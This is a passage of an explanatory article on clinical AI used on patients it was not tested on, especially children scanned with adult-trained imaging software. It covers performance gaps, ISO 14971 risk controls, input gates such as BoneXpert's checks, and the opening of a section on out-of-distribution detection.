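# Out-of-scope warnings and deployment safeguards for clinical AI used on patients it was not tested on

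## How clinical AI reaches patients it was not tested on

Clinical AI is software that reads medical data, such as an X-ray, an ultrasound image or a patient's record, and returns a finding, a measurement or an estimate of risk. Regulators treat it as a medical device when it serves diagnosis or treatment. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of products authorised for clinical use at about a thousand. The manufacturer of each product states its intended use, which is the purpose and the patients it is meant for. The manufacturer also measures the product's performance on data from a group of patients, called the tested population. The intended patients may differ from the tested population, and a hospital's patients may belong to neither group.

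The best-documented case of clinical AI used outside its tested population is children examined with software made for adults. Similar problems arise when patients have skin tones, or hospitals have scanners, that were not included in testing. Manufacturers and hospitals can guard against such use by checking the input before the model runs, withholding doubtful results, or adding labels and on-screen warnings that leave the decision to the clinician.

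### From training data to an answer

In the final draft of its guidance on machine learning in medical devices, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2026) describes the usual sequence from training to use. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs fit the training data. Developers then measure the trained model's performance on test data, which must not overlap with the training data. The model is then used on new patients. The finished guidance, which ISO published in June 2026, does not cover large language models or other generative AI.

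Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, trained models to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on four large collections of mostly adult chest X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Each model had 89 million parameters. At each training step, the algorithm adjusted these parameters to reduce the model's error on 32 images, half of them showing cardiomegaly. After up to 50 passes through the data, the researchers kept the version with the lowest error on images held back for that purpose.

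Such a model outputs a number between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose the cut-off above which the output counts as "cardiomegaly". Hua and colleagues chose the cut-off that maximised sensitivity + specificity − 1 on another set of mostly adult images. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag.

The model has no way to decline an input. It applies a fixed sequence of arithmetic to a grid of pixel values, so any picture that fits the grid produces a number on one side of the cut-off or the other. An image of a newborn's chest gets a result in the same format as any other patient's, and so would a photograph of a car. If developers want the software to refuse an input, they have to build a separate component to do it.

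Keeping test data separate from training data prevents a model from scoring well by memorising its training cases, but it doesn't reveal gaps that both sets share. If both come from the same adult clinics, the test score measures performance only on adults at those clinics. When a hospital installs the software, staff typically connect it to the image archive and write a routing rule that sends it, say, every frontal chest X-ray. Unless the rule filters by age, it will also send infants' X-rays.

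Hua and colleagues ran their four models on healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam. Because the children were healthy, every "cardiomegaly" result was a false alarm. False alarms were more common in younger children (the correlation with age was −0.93), whichever adult dataset was used for training. Healthy adults showed no consistent trend with age.

### Outside the label, or inside it and untested

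An AI tool intended for adults is out of scope when it is used on a child. Three paediatric device specialists write in Policywise's *Beyond the label* that off-label use of drugs and devices is already widespread in paediatrics, because most products have no specific US authorisation for children. In 2022, according to Laborie and colleagues, only 6 of 196 radiology AI tools authorised by the FDA, the US regulator, were specifically for children. A clinician may not know that a use is off-label, since nearly 60% of authorised AI devices do not state a patient age.

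A patient can also fit a tool's intended use but fall outside the population it was tested on. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*, most AI for chest imaging is trained and validated on adults in high-income settings. If a district hospital in a poorer country uses such a tool, labelled for adults, its staff can follow the label exactly and still use the tool on adults from a population it was not tested on.

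Clinical AI can also reach children it was not tested on. Laborie and colleagues, citing an earlier survey of FDA records, report that of 149 AI devices labelled for paediatric use in 2024, 28 had validation data that included children and 22 had validation data from adults only. No information was available for the other 99. Scanning a ten-year-old with one of the 22 devices validated only on adults is within its intended use, so a check based on the label would not flag it.

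Whether a patient falls outside a tool's label or only outside its test data matters for every safeguard. A rule that blocks patients under 18 can stop an adult tool from being used on a child, but it doesn't help when the label permits the patient and the test data doesn't cover them.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop and test a model and the data it receives in use. A model learns from pairs of an input x (the image) and a correct answer y (disease or no disease), which have a joint distribution P(x, y). That distribution can change in several ways, with different consequences.

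**Changed inputs.** The distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the meaning of a given input, P(y | x), stays the same. One study in Laborie and colleagues' review changed almost nothing but the input. It ran a commercial detector of lung nodules (small round spots that may be cancer) on CT scans of the same 30 adolescents, using slices 1 mm thick and then 3 mm thick. The detector found 39% of the nodules on the thin slices and 26% on the thick ones. Children's scans routinely differ from adults' in similar ways because radiologists keep the dose low, which adds noise and alters contrast, and algorithms trained on adults' high-dose CT often do worse on these scans, according to *Current State and Future of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology*. Some input changes have little further effect on performance. When researchers simulated lower radiation doses for the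 same detector, down to a quarter of the original, its already poor sensitivity barely changed.

**Changed disease frequency.** Here the frequency of disease, P(y), changes, but sick patients look the same as before, and so do healthy ones. The review includes a test of a thyroid program, AI-Thyroid, on two groups of children, one in South Korea and one in the United States. In one group 41.0% of the nodules were malignant, and in the other 17.8%. The program ranked nodules about equally well in both, with an AUROC of 0.913 to 0.929. (For a diagnostic model, AUROC is the chance that it scores a random sick patient above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) But a positive result is less reliable where malignancy is rarer. If sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, which is within the ranges found in these children, a positive result is correct about 80% of the time where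 41.0% of nodules are malignant, and about 55% of the time where 17.8% are.

**The link between input and disease changes.** The same image then implies a different probability of disease, P(y | x). Vertebrae that taper toward the front suggest a fracture in an adult, but mild tapering is normal in a growing child. Software built for adult spines labels many of these normal variants as fractures, and one such program still missed more than half of the real mild fractures.

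A child's chest X-ray can involve all of these at once, which makes it hard to tell what went wrong. To separate them, Hua and colleagues adjusted the children's images to match the contrast of the adult ones. The false alarms in the youngest children persisted, so contrast is not the main problem. An infant's heart takes up a larger share of the chest than an adult's, and proportions that would be a sign of disease in an adult are normal at that age. A changed link between appearance and disease is also hard to catch with out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a statistical test of whether an input looks unlike the training data, because the image may look ordinary.

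### How far adult-trained models fall in children

Laborie and colleagues screened 5,642 abstracts from 2014 to 2025 for studies that ran an unmodified adult model on patients under 21. They found 20 studies, covering 16 groups of between 30 and 7,357 patients, and 18 reported worse performance. Nine studies tested segmentation, which means tracing the outline of an organ or lesion. The others tested lesion detection, image classification or both. Segmentation is usually measured with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the software's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

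| Task | Measure | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the lungs on X-ray | Dice | 0.95 | 0.37 under age 2; 0.83 at 2–11; 0.94 at 11–18 |
| Outlining organs on CT | Dice, by organ | 0.80–0.92 | 0.07–0.65 at ages 0–2 |
| Outlining organs on CT (TotalSegmentator) | Dice, mean | 0.81 | 0.73 at ages 0–16 |
| Finding lung nodules on CT, deep learning | Sensitivity | 95.5% | 53.1% at ages 4–17 |
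| Finding lung nodules on CT, older method | Sensitivity | 83.9% | 68.4% at ages 4–17 |
| Recognising pneumonia on X-ray | AUROC | 0.95 | 0.82 at ages 1–5 |
| Finding eight abnormalities on X-ray (Lunit Insight) | Accuracy | 97–99% | 87.5% under age 18 |

A single study tested both nodule detectors. The deep learning detector was clearly better than the other in adults but clearly worse in children, so a hospital that chose between them on adult evidence would have picked the weaker one for its young patients. Nodule size explains part of the drop in performance in children, whose nodules averaged 5.4 mm across, compared with 11.0 mm in adults.

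The adult-to-child gaps are weaker evidence than the table suggests. Many of the adult figures come from the vendor or from earlier papers with different patients and readers. Half of the children's datasets came from a single hospital, and all were retrospective. According to the review, most radiology models also lose accuracy on any outside data, so some of each drop would probably have appeared in adults at a new hospital too.

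The differences by age among the children are stronger evidence, because the hospital, software and readers stay the same while only age varies. With Lunit Insight, 81.5% of the wrong results were in children aged 2 or younger. Leaving out those children and the cardiomegaly findings brought accuracy to 96.9%, close to the adult level. A good average can hide poor performance in the youngest children. In a later study of the same product, the AUROC in children was at least 0.973 for every type of lesion, but the software caught only half of the cases of pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) in the youngest group. Lowering the cut-off from 15% to 11% raised that to 60%.

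Some tools perform about as well in children as in adults. A commercial program that outlines organs in the head and neck did so when patients lay in a standard position, but it failed in both groups when they lay in unusual positions. AI-Thyroid's AUROC in children was close to the 0.922 to 0.938 reported for adults. The review's figures suggest that a brain-outlining program may also work as well in children, with a Dice score of 0.82 compared with 0.715 to 0.760 in adults, though those numbers come from separate studies.

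Policywise illustrates the danger with a different thyroid program that did much worse, with a specificity of 36% in children. *Thyroid Nodules on Ultrasound in Children and Young Adults* (Yang, Page and colleagues, 2023) reports this figure from a test of a deep learning algorithm on 139 patients with one nodule each, 56 of them malignant. The algorithm flagged 49 of the 56 cancers, but also 53 of the 83 benign nodules. Three radiologists judging the same images by overall impression correctly identified an average of 79.9% of the benign nodules, but only 58.3% of the cancers.

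The algorithm's 36% specificity in younger patients, with a confidence interval of 25.6% to 46.8%, is about 16 percentage points below the 52% found in an earlier test on 99 nodules in adults. Policywise writes that the algorithm produced false positives "nearly two-thirds of the time", which is true for benign nodules, but 38% of all the patients got a false alarm. The upper age limit was 21 and the median age was 17.5. Yang and colleagues were fairly positive, suggesting that the algorithm might help to decide which children need a needle biopsy. A hospital that used it this way would miss few cancers but would biopsy many children with benign nodules.

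Errors that miss disease are more dangerous. AuntMinnieEurope's *Review highlights opportunities and risks of AI in pediatric imaging* reports on an August 2026 review that mentions an adult-trained detector with a sensitivity as low as 19% for tuberculosis on children's chest X-rays. At that level, which is the bottom of a range, the software would miss about four in five children with the disease. Software that sorts the radiologist's queue could do harm less visibly, by moving a child's urgent scan down the list. The American College of Radiology, the US radiologists' professional body, publicly warned about this in 2022. Laborie and colleagues looked for original studies of such sorting tools in children and found none. The 20 studies they did find measure errors on stored images, so how many children have been harmed remains unknown.

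### Children's share of imaging datasets

This is partly because developers have few images of children to work with. *Underrepresentation of children in public medical imaging datasets* (Hua et al., final version in Nature Health, 24 April 2026) covers 203 public datasets, a third of which carried no patient ages, according to AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*. In the 135 with usable ages, children made up 6,026 of 512,608 patients, or 1.2%. *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (Cincinnati Children’s, 2026) compares that with children's 22% share of the US population. The fairer comparison is with their share of US imaging examinations, about 4%, which is still more than three times their share of patients in the datasets.

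The shortage of children's images depends on the type of scan. The ratio of adult to child images was about 6 to 1 for ultrasound, 128 to 1 for X-ray, 298 to 1 for MRI and 317 to 1 for CT. These ratios can change a lot with the datasets counted. The 2025 preprint, which covered 181 datasets, reported 47 to 1 for X-ray, but 70% of its children's X-rays came from a single collection made for estimating bone age, which is of little use for building a chest model.

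Ages also disappear when researchers merge old datasets into new ones. The preprint found 16 datasets that reused earlier data, eight of which dropped ages that their sources had recorded. For MedSAM, a general-purpose medical segmentation model trained on 26 public datasets, Hua and colleagues estimated that 14 of 8,508 patients were children. A developer who starts from a merged dataset without ages cannot later test by age. The count excludes private data that manufacturers buy and collect, so it describes the research that feeds into products better than the products themselves.

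### The order of controls in ISO 14971

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, requires manufacturers to identify what can go wrong, estimate the risk and reduce it to an acceptable level. It also ranks the ways of reducing risk. FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) lists them "in order of preference and effectiveness", and *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, gives the same order for the current edition.

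Inherently safe design ranks first among safety measures. It makes the hazard impossible, as with a connector that does not fit the wrong socket. Protective measures in the device, such as guards, software interlocks and alarms, rank second. Information for safety, meaning manuals, written warnings and training, ranks last. According to FDA, it ranks low because users have to remember the information or look it up, the manual may not be at hand, and people gradually forget their training.

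FDA's examples are things like low-battery alerts. Applied by analogy, they give the safeguards for clinical AI the following places.

| Safeguard | How it works | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing on the missing group | Closes the gap itself | Safe design |
| Input gate | A fixed rule, for example on age or image quality, stops an input before the model analyses it | Protective measure |
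| OOD detection | A statistical test blocks or flags an input that looks unlike the training data | Protective measure |
| Abstention (selective prediction) | The software withholds its output on some cases and leaves them to the clinician | Protective measure |
| Warning triggered by the case | A message appears when this patient or image is out of scope | Protective measure |
| Standing caution | The same line appears with every result | Information |
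| Labelling, including model cards | Instructions, warnings and stated limits come with the device; a model card is a short structured summary of purpose, data, performance and limits | Information |

On-screen warnings fall between protective measures and information. FDA counts alerts and warning screens as protective measures, while BSI counts alarms as protective measures but warnings as information. It is sensible to classify a message by whether it responds to the case in hand, so that a notice shown only when a child's scan arrives counts as a protective measure, like an alarm, and a sentence printed under every result counts as information, like the manual.

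The protective measures also differ in whether they depend on someone to act. An input gate can block a scan with nobody watching, whereas a warning works only if a busy person reads it and acts on it. Automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong) and alert fatigue (the decline in attention to alerts after many irrelevant ones) both make that less likely.

BSI notes that a manufacturer can restrict the intended use, for example to exclude vulnerable patients, if no practicable control makes the risk acceptable and the benefits do not outweigh it. For clinical AI, the restriction is often "adults only". This puts children outside the intended use, but the software can still process a child's scan. Without a check that blocks such scans, the clinician sees the exclusion only as text at the bottom of the order. Policywise worries that a duty to declare paediatric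 suitability would encourage such exclusions, since printing "not indicated for pediatric use" costs a company far less than a study in children.

FDA expects manufacturers to combine several controls, because any one of them may be only partly effective, and to test the ones they choose. If users make serious errors in the final test, FDA's nonbinding guidance treats a promise to rewrite the instructions or add training as unacceptable without new data showing that the change worked.

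## Fixed checks on the patient record and the image before the model runs

The simplest safeguard is the input gate. A rule such as "refuse anyone under 18" needs no statistics and gives the same answer every time, but it works only if the patient's record includes the correct age.

### From the scanner to the model

Hospitals store scans as DICOM files, the international standard for medical images. Each file contains the picture and a header, a list of labelled fields such as birth date, sex, body part, view and scanner model. The hospital's booking system typically fills in some fields, the scanner fills in others, and staff choose the rest by hand.

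A complete gate for an adults-only chest X-ray tool would work like this:

1. The hospital's routing rule sends the AI server a copy of the scan. According to AZmed's *How an X-ray moves through a radiology AI tool*, the original goes to the archive as usual, so a refusal by the AI does not hold up the radiologist.
2. The software reads the header. It works out the patient's age from the birth date and the scan date and compares it with the limit. It also checks that it supports the body part, the view and the scanner.
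3. The software measures the picture itself, for example how sharp it is or whether the whole chest is in the frame.
4. If everything passes, the model runs. If something fails, the software either runs the model and attaches a warning, or refuses and gives a reason.

The manufacturer builds everything except the routing rule. The hospital controls that rule, so it can add its own age filter to a product that lacks one.

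### Cleared devices with and without a described gate

Some FDA summaries of cleared devices describe a check that inputs must pass before the model runs. BoneView 1.1-US, from the French company Gleamer, marks suspected fractures on X-rays. According to FDA (2023), it covers most parts of the arm and leg in patients aged 2 and over, but the pelvis, hip, thigh, ribs and spine only in patients over 21. The software therefore has to check age and body part together, because a 15-year-old's wrist is within the intended use but the same patient's hip is not.

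BoneView reports "NOT AVAILABLE" instead of a fracture result when it identifies images as outside its indications, and it can also print a caution below the image. FDA's summary does not specify whether the software identifies these images from the header, the picture or both, and it gives no figures on how often the check is right.

The previous version of BoneView used the same algorithm as the current one but was for adults only, whatever the body part. To lower the age limit, Gleamer tested the algorithm on 2,000 X-rays of patients aged 2 to 21. At the more sensitive of its two settings, it detected 90.9% of the fractures, compared with 92.8% in adults. At the stricter setting, it detected 79.2%, compared with 84.1% in adults. An age limit checked before the model runs can thus reflect which ages the manufacturer has tested the model on, and the limit can change without any change to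 the model.

Tempus ECG-AF looks at an electrocardiogram (ECG) for signs that a patient will develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, within a year. It is for patients aged 65 or over with no history of the condition, no pacemaker or implanted defibrillator, and no heart surgery in the past 30 days. According to *Tempus ECG-AF* by Innolitics, a software firm that republishes FDA's device records, the program takes in the patient's ECG, age and sex, and checks the data's format and quality before the model runs. It accepts recordings only from GE and Philips machines that take 500 samples a second. Innolitics reports the same check in Tempus's program for detecting a weakly pumping heart.

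Tempus ECG-AF can return "unclassifiable" instead of a risk result. In its instructions, Tempus tells clinicians that the cause may be the tracing or "associated patient data", and that they should continue evaluating the patient as usual. Tempus does not state there whether being under 65 is enough to trigger this result.

An age rule would be particularly useful for this product. About 59% of the 1.6 million ECGs used to develop the model came from patients under 65, but Tempus tested its performance only in patients aged 65 and over. A detector that compares new ECGs with the training data would therefore not flag a 50-year-old's ECG as unusual, and only a rule with an explicit age limit would stop the model from running on it.

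Other devices state an age limit, but their public records describe no check that enforces it. Automatic Anatomy Recognition (AAR) outlines organs on CT scans so that clinicians can plan radiotherapy around them. According to Innolitics' *Automatic Anatomy Recognition (AAR)*, the product is contraindicated for patients under 18, yet it processes scans "with no human intervention" and accepts them from any scanner that follows the DICOM standard. These summaries are brief, so AAR may have an age check that its record leaves out. If it has none, the clinician will review the outlines of a child's organs in another company's planning software, where AAR's age limit may not appear.

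A gate can also select which images from an examination to use. ProstatID, which marks suspected cancer on prostate MRI scans, picks out the image series it needs and deletes the others, according to Innolitics. It supports only certain scanners, listed by make and magnet strength.

Where a refusal appears also matters. When DeepTek CXR Analyzer fails to process a chest X-ray, it writes a readable error message to a log, according to Innolitics. If it analyses the image and finds nothing, it prints "No Suspicious ROI(s) Detected" on a copy of the image (ROI means region of interest). A radiologist who never opens the log would learn of a failure only by noticing that the copy is missing, and might not know why.

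### BoneXpert's six checks

BoneXpert, a program that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray, has the best-documented set of checks. Bone age measures how mature the skeleton is, and doctors use it to diagnose and treat growth disorders. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* (Martin, Calder and colleagues, 2022) describes version 3 of the program. One of the researchers works for Visiana, which makes BoneXpert.

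BoneXpert outlines 21 bones in the fingers, palm and forearm, estimates an age for each and averages them. Some of its checks have to run partway through this analysis, because the software can't check a bone until it has found that bone. Two checks drop individual bones, and four can reject the whole image. The table shows how many of 14,036 X-rays each of those four rejected. The X-rays came from two US children's hospitals, and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released them for a 2017 contest.

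| Check | Rule | RSNA images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Bone appearance | Drop a bone whose shape or density does not fit the software's model of bones without severe abnormalities | Applies to single bones |
| Agreement between bones | Drop a bone whose age is too far from the average of all the bones | Applies to single bones |
| Number of bones | Reject the image if fewer than 8 bones remain | 59 |
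| Too sharp | Reject if the sharpness score is above 13 | 80 |
| Too blurred | Reject if the sharpness score is below 4 | 0 |
| Missing radius | Reject a nearly mature hand if the software has dropped the radius, a forearm bone | 4 |

The agreement check allows one bone's estimated age to differ from the average by up to 2.4 years when the bone age is above 7. Below 7, the allowance decreases linearly to 1.2 years at birth, so at a bone age of 3.5 it is 1.8 years. If a child's bones average 3.5 years and one finger bone is estimated at 5.6, BoneXpert leaves that bone out and uses the rest. It can do this because the bones mature under the same hormonal control, and each one gives a separate estimate of the same quantity.

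The sharpness score measures how steep the edges of three palm bones are. Film X-rays average between 5 and 6.5. Scores above 13 come from scanner software that exaggerates edges, and the hospital can prevent them by choosing a milder setting. The radius matters in older teenagers because it is the only bone that keeps changing until the skeleton is fully mature. The radius check applies once the short bones reach an average age of 17 in boys or 15 in girls.

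Martin and colleagues give the rejection rate as 0.4%, but that covers only the 59 images with too few bones. Including the other 84 rejections brings the total to 143 images, or 1.0%. Researchers can bypass the sharpness and radius checks to get a result for every image, but these checks always apply in clinical use.

The minimum of 8 bones is a compromise, and Martin and colleagues write that any number from 5 to 11 would have merit. A minimum of 11 would have rejected another 29 images. The paper shows four of these, all of hands that are far from typical. One hand lacks the whole second finger, and others have short or misshapen bones that suggest a genetic disorder. BoneXpert still gave each a bone age, based on 9 or 10 of the 21 bones.

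The researchers looked for bad results among accepted images using 8,250 X-rays of patients with growth and hormone disorders in Tübingen, Germany. BoneXpert and the original human rating differed by more than 1.8 years in 121 cases. Three doctors rated these again without seeing either figure. BoneXpert differed from their average by more than 1.5 years in 6 cases, and the original rating did so in 72.

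That is a good result for the software, with some reservations. The three doctors were co-authors, and the images had also served as training data. The search would also have missed any case where the software and the first doctor made the same mistake.

### Errors in hands that look normal

BoneXpert checks for bones that are malformed, badly positioned or inconsistent with neighbouring bones. These checks aren't designed to catch an error that affects a healthy hand as a whole. Martin and colleagues found a possible example in X-rays of healthy children from four ethnic groups in Los Angeles. They measured the root mean square error, a measure of typical error size that gives extra weight to large errors.

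| Group | Error in girls (years) | Error in boys (years) |
|---|---|---|
| African-American | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Hispanic | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Asian | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Caucasian | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The confidence interval for African-American girls runs from 0.65 to 0.85 years, well separated from the other groups. Their bones were healthy, so the appearance check would be unlikely to drop them. The agreement check compares the bones of one hand only with each other. If all 21 are estimated to be a year too old, the average is also a year too old, and no single bone stands out.

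A check on the header would not help either, because it lists the same age and sex for these girls as for others. Including the children in the training data was not enough to close the gap. Martin and colleagues do not explain the gap, but they measured error against the average of two human ratings, so some of it may come from the ratings.

The previous version of BoneXpert had a different gap, at the bottom of its age range. It worked down to a bone age of about 2.5 years in boys and 2 in girls. It rejected most but not all images below that, and relied on users to exclude the youngest children. A rule based on a child's actual age could not have done this reliably, because the limit applied to bone age, which the software itself measures. A three-year-old with delayed growth can have a bone age under two.

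Version 3 removed the limit by adding training images of healthy French children from the age of one month. On images from other sources, the error for bone ages below 2 years was 0.41 years in boys and 0.33 in girls, smaller than in older children. There is little evidence for children under six months. In ISO 14971 terms, this change replaces an instruction to the user with safe design.

### A bone-age program with no gate

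Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021), in *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, tested a free web application from the company 16Bit. The company's model had won the 2017 RSNA contest with an average error of 4.3 months. BoneXpert's error on the same 200 test images was 4.1 months, so the two were almost equally accurate on those images.

The researchers gave the application 50 hand X-rays and then 50 images of each of seven wrong kinds: elbow X-rays, chest X-rays, street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. It returned a bone age for all 350 wrong images without showing a warning. Each took about 1.1 seconds, the same as a hand X-ray. The website did not tell users to upload only hand X-rays.

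Someone is more likely to send a bone-age application a mislabelled X-ray by accident than a photograph of a house, and the application's wrong answers for X-rays of other body parts were believable. For elbow X-rays from children aged 1 to 18, with an average age of 10.3, its average bone-age estimate was 5.2 years. For chest X-rays from children aged 1 to 5, its average estimate was 11.2 years, and 49 of the 50 estimates were above 5. A doctor who saw only the number might conclude that the child had a growth disorder.

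Yi and colleagues tested only 16Bit's free application, and they note that the commercial version, Physis, may have an input check. BoneXpert's makers have put their check online so doctors can try it on their own images. Martin and colleagues report that it rejects shoulder X-rays, chest X-rays, and hand X-rays with black and white reversed.

Confirming that the image shows a hand isn't enough, however. Researchers at the University of Maryland tested a leading bone-age model on hand X-rays they had altered in simple ways that occur in practice. The model had done well on X-rays from outside sources, but its results on the altered images were inconsistent, with errors large enough to matter clinically, according to AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022). A gate would have to test for each such change, so its designers would have to anticipate them all.

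### Refused images in Thai eye clinics

A gate can also reject too many cases. Google ran into this problem in Thailand with software that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. They found a conflict between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could produce.

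Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for 4.5 million patients, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and an answer could take ten weeks. Google's software could in principle give an answer in ten minutes, but Google had trained it on high-quality photographs and set it to reject any below a certain standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images.

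Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, explains that a blurred or dark area may hide the part of the retina that the software needs to analyze. The rule therefore worked as intended, but it caused problems for patients and nurses. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those without a car or paid time off. Nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs, and were especially frustrated when the software rejected one in which they could see no sign of disease. Each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*.

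Scottish screening records, which involve no AI gate, give a rough idea of whether such follow-up visits are necessary. *Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports on 3,567 people whose photographs were unreadable at their first screening. At their next one, 61.6% had no retinopathy, 10.0% had some, and 28.4% had unreadable photographs again. So the nurses may well have been right about most of their patients. But about one in seven of the Scottish patients who later had a readable photograph had retinopathy, and a rule that ignored unreadable images would have left them out.

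Quality rules also affect some patients more than others. *Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports that the share of patients with unreadable images in a US eye-screening programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives rose from 6.8% under age 50 to 31.8% at 70 and over. An image-quality check with the same standard would turn away the oldest patients at more than four times the rate of the youngest, even though age is not one of its criteria.

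Drops that widen the pupils can reduce the number of unreadable eye photographs. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* reports on 700 patients photographed with a hand-held camera. At least one eye was unreadable in 31.0% of them before the drops and in 11.4% after.

In Thailand, the researchers kept the image check but changed what happened after it rejected an image. Previously, every rejection had led to a referral. Now eye specialists reviewed the image and the patient's records before deciding whether to refer. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), a later study at nine Thai clinics, found that the software caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening retinopathy, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its work. The programme referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients,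 counting referrals for disease, poor eyesight and unreadable images together.

### Missing, wrong and unrecorded information

A check that relies on the image header needs the relevant fields to be filled in correctly. The DICOM standard requires a birth date field but allows it to be empty, and the age field is optional. Hospitals may also remove birth dates along with names before they send scans to a cloud service, so an age check that runs there has no age to use.

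A check can also fail when the field is filled in. Emergency departments sometimes register an unidentified patient with a placeholder birth date such as 1 January 1900, and a child registered this way would pass any adults-only rule. The age field holds three digits and a letter for the unit, so "018M" means 18 months, and software that reads only the digits would treat a toddler as an adult.

Innolitics reports that OsteoDetect, a program that finds wrist fractures, is for adults aged 22 and over. It also reports that the program's labelling requires images to have proper DICOM tags, the codes that identify header fields, and warns that performance "may be reduced" if the tags are incorrect. The warning implies that the software can run on images with incorrect tags. The hospital is then responsible for the accuracy of its tags, which the radiologist who reads the result may never see.

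Manufacturers can catch some wrong header entries by comparing them with the image. Yi and colleagues suggest training a separate model to recognise the body part and view before the main analysis starts. If the header indicates a hand and the image shows an elbow, the software can stop. Training this model requires labelled examples of both suitable and unsuitable images, and the model can make mistakes of its own.

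Some limits depend on facts that never reach the software. Tempus ECG-AF excludes patients who have had heart surgery in the past 30 days, but its listed inputs are the ECG, age and sex. The ECG may show atrial fibrillation during the recording or a pacemaker that is firing, but it won't show the date of an operation or an episode of atrial fibrillation last year that has since stopped. To enforce those limits, the hospital would have to check the patient's wider medical record before sending the ECG, or rely on the clinician to remember them.

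When a field in the patient record is empty, the designer has to choose whether the tool runs or refuses. If 100 scans arrive without an age, about 4 will be children's, assuming they match US imaging as a whole. An adults-only tool that refuses all 100 will withhold results from about 96 adults to avoid running on 4 children. If it runs on all 100, the 4 children will get results from a model that isn't intended for them. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to prefer running, since customers will notice 96 missing results sooner than 4 unreliable ones.

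The better choice depends on what happens to a refused scan. In a hospital where a radiologist reads every X-ray, a refusal does little harm because the patient still gets an ordinary reading. In the Thai clinics, a refusal could mean that the patient loses a day's work and has to make a journey. If staff are still with the patient, the software can avoid the choice by prompting them for the missing age before continuing.

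## Statistical detection of unfamiliar inputs

An input gate stops only the problems its designers anticipated. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outlines the liver on scans for radiotherapy. Clinicians found 96% of its outlines acceptable, but it did badly on two scans that showed things absent from its training data, namely fluid in the abdomen and a stent. A gate that checked age, body part and scanner would probably have accepted both scans.

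Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection doesn't need a list of possible problems, because it checks for any difference from the training data. It is hard to decide how to measure that difference and how large a difference is too large.

### A score and a threshold

Every detector turns an input x into a single number s(x), which is higher the less the input resembles the training data. The detector raises an alarm if

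s(x) > τ

where τ is a threshold that the developers choose in advance. Some papers reverse the sign, so that a high score means a familiar input, but the rule is otherwise the same.

Developers usually choose τ using only familiar cases. They run the detector on held-out images from the same source as the training data and set τ so that 95% of them pass. With 200 held-out images, τ would be just above the 190th-lowest score. Kahya, Chen and colleagues (2026) follow this convention in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images*.

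This fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, as long as the hospital's ordinary patients resemble the held-out ones. The share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector catches still depends on which ones arrive, and the developers can't know this beforehand.

Researchers report a detector's AUROC, which covers all possible thresholds. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate unfamiliar inputs as more familiar than those that actually are familiar.

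Many papers add a second measure, FPR95, but they define it in two ways. In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025) set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar scans and report the share of familiar scans flagged by mistake. Others set it to pass 95% of familiar inputs and report the share of unfamiliar ones that also pass. The first figure measures false alarms and the second measures misses, so readers can't safely compare the two.

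The results also depend on how much the test images differ from the training data. Near-OOD images differ slightly, such as a child's chest X-ray sent to a model trained on adults, while far-OOD images differ grossly, such as a photograph of a car.

### Scores from the model's answer

Most of the detectors below are added to a finished model and use numbers it already computes, so the manufacturer does not have to retrain it. Lotfi and colleagues point out that this matters when a regulator has approved one specific version.

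A neural network processes an image in layers. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, which summarise the image. The last layer converts the features into one raw score, or logit, for each possible answer. If f₁, f₂ and so on are the logits, the softmax formula turns them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

**Maximum softmax probability** is the oldest and simplest basis for a detector. Its score is s(x) = 1 − max pᵢ, so an image counts as unfamiliar when even the model's top answer has a low probability. The method assumes that this probability is lower for images unlike those the model was trained on.

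One weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a two-answer model gives one image logits of 5 and 1, and another logits of 2 and −2. The gap is 4 for both images, so both get a top probability of 98.2%, even though the second produced much weaker evidence for either answer.

**The energy score** keeps the information that softmax discards:

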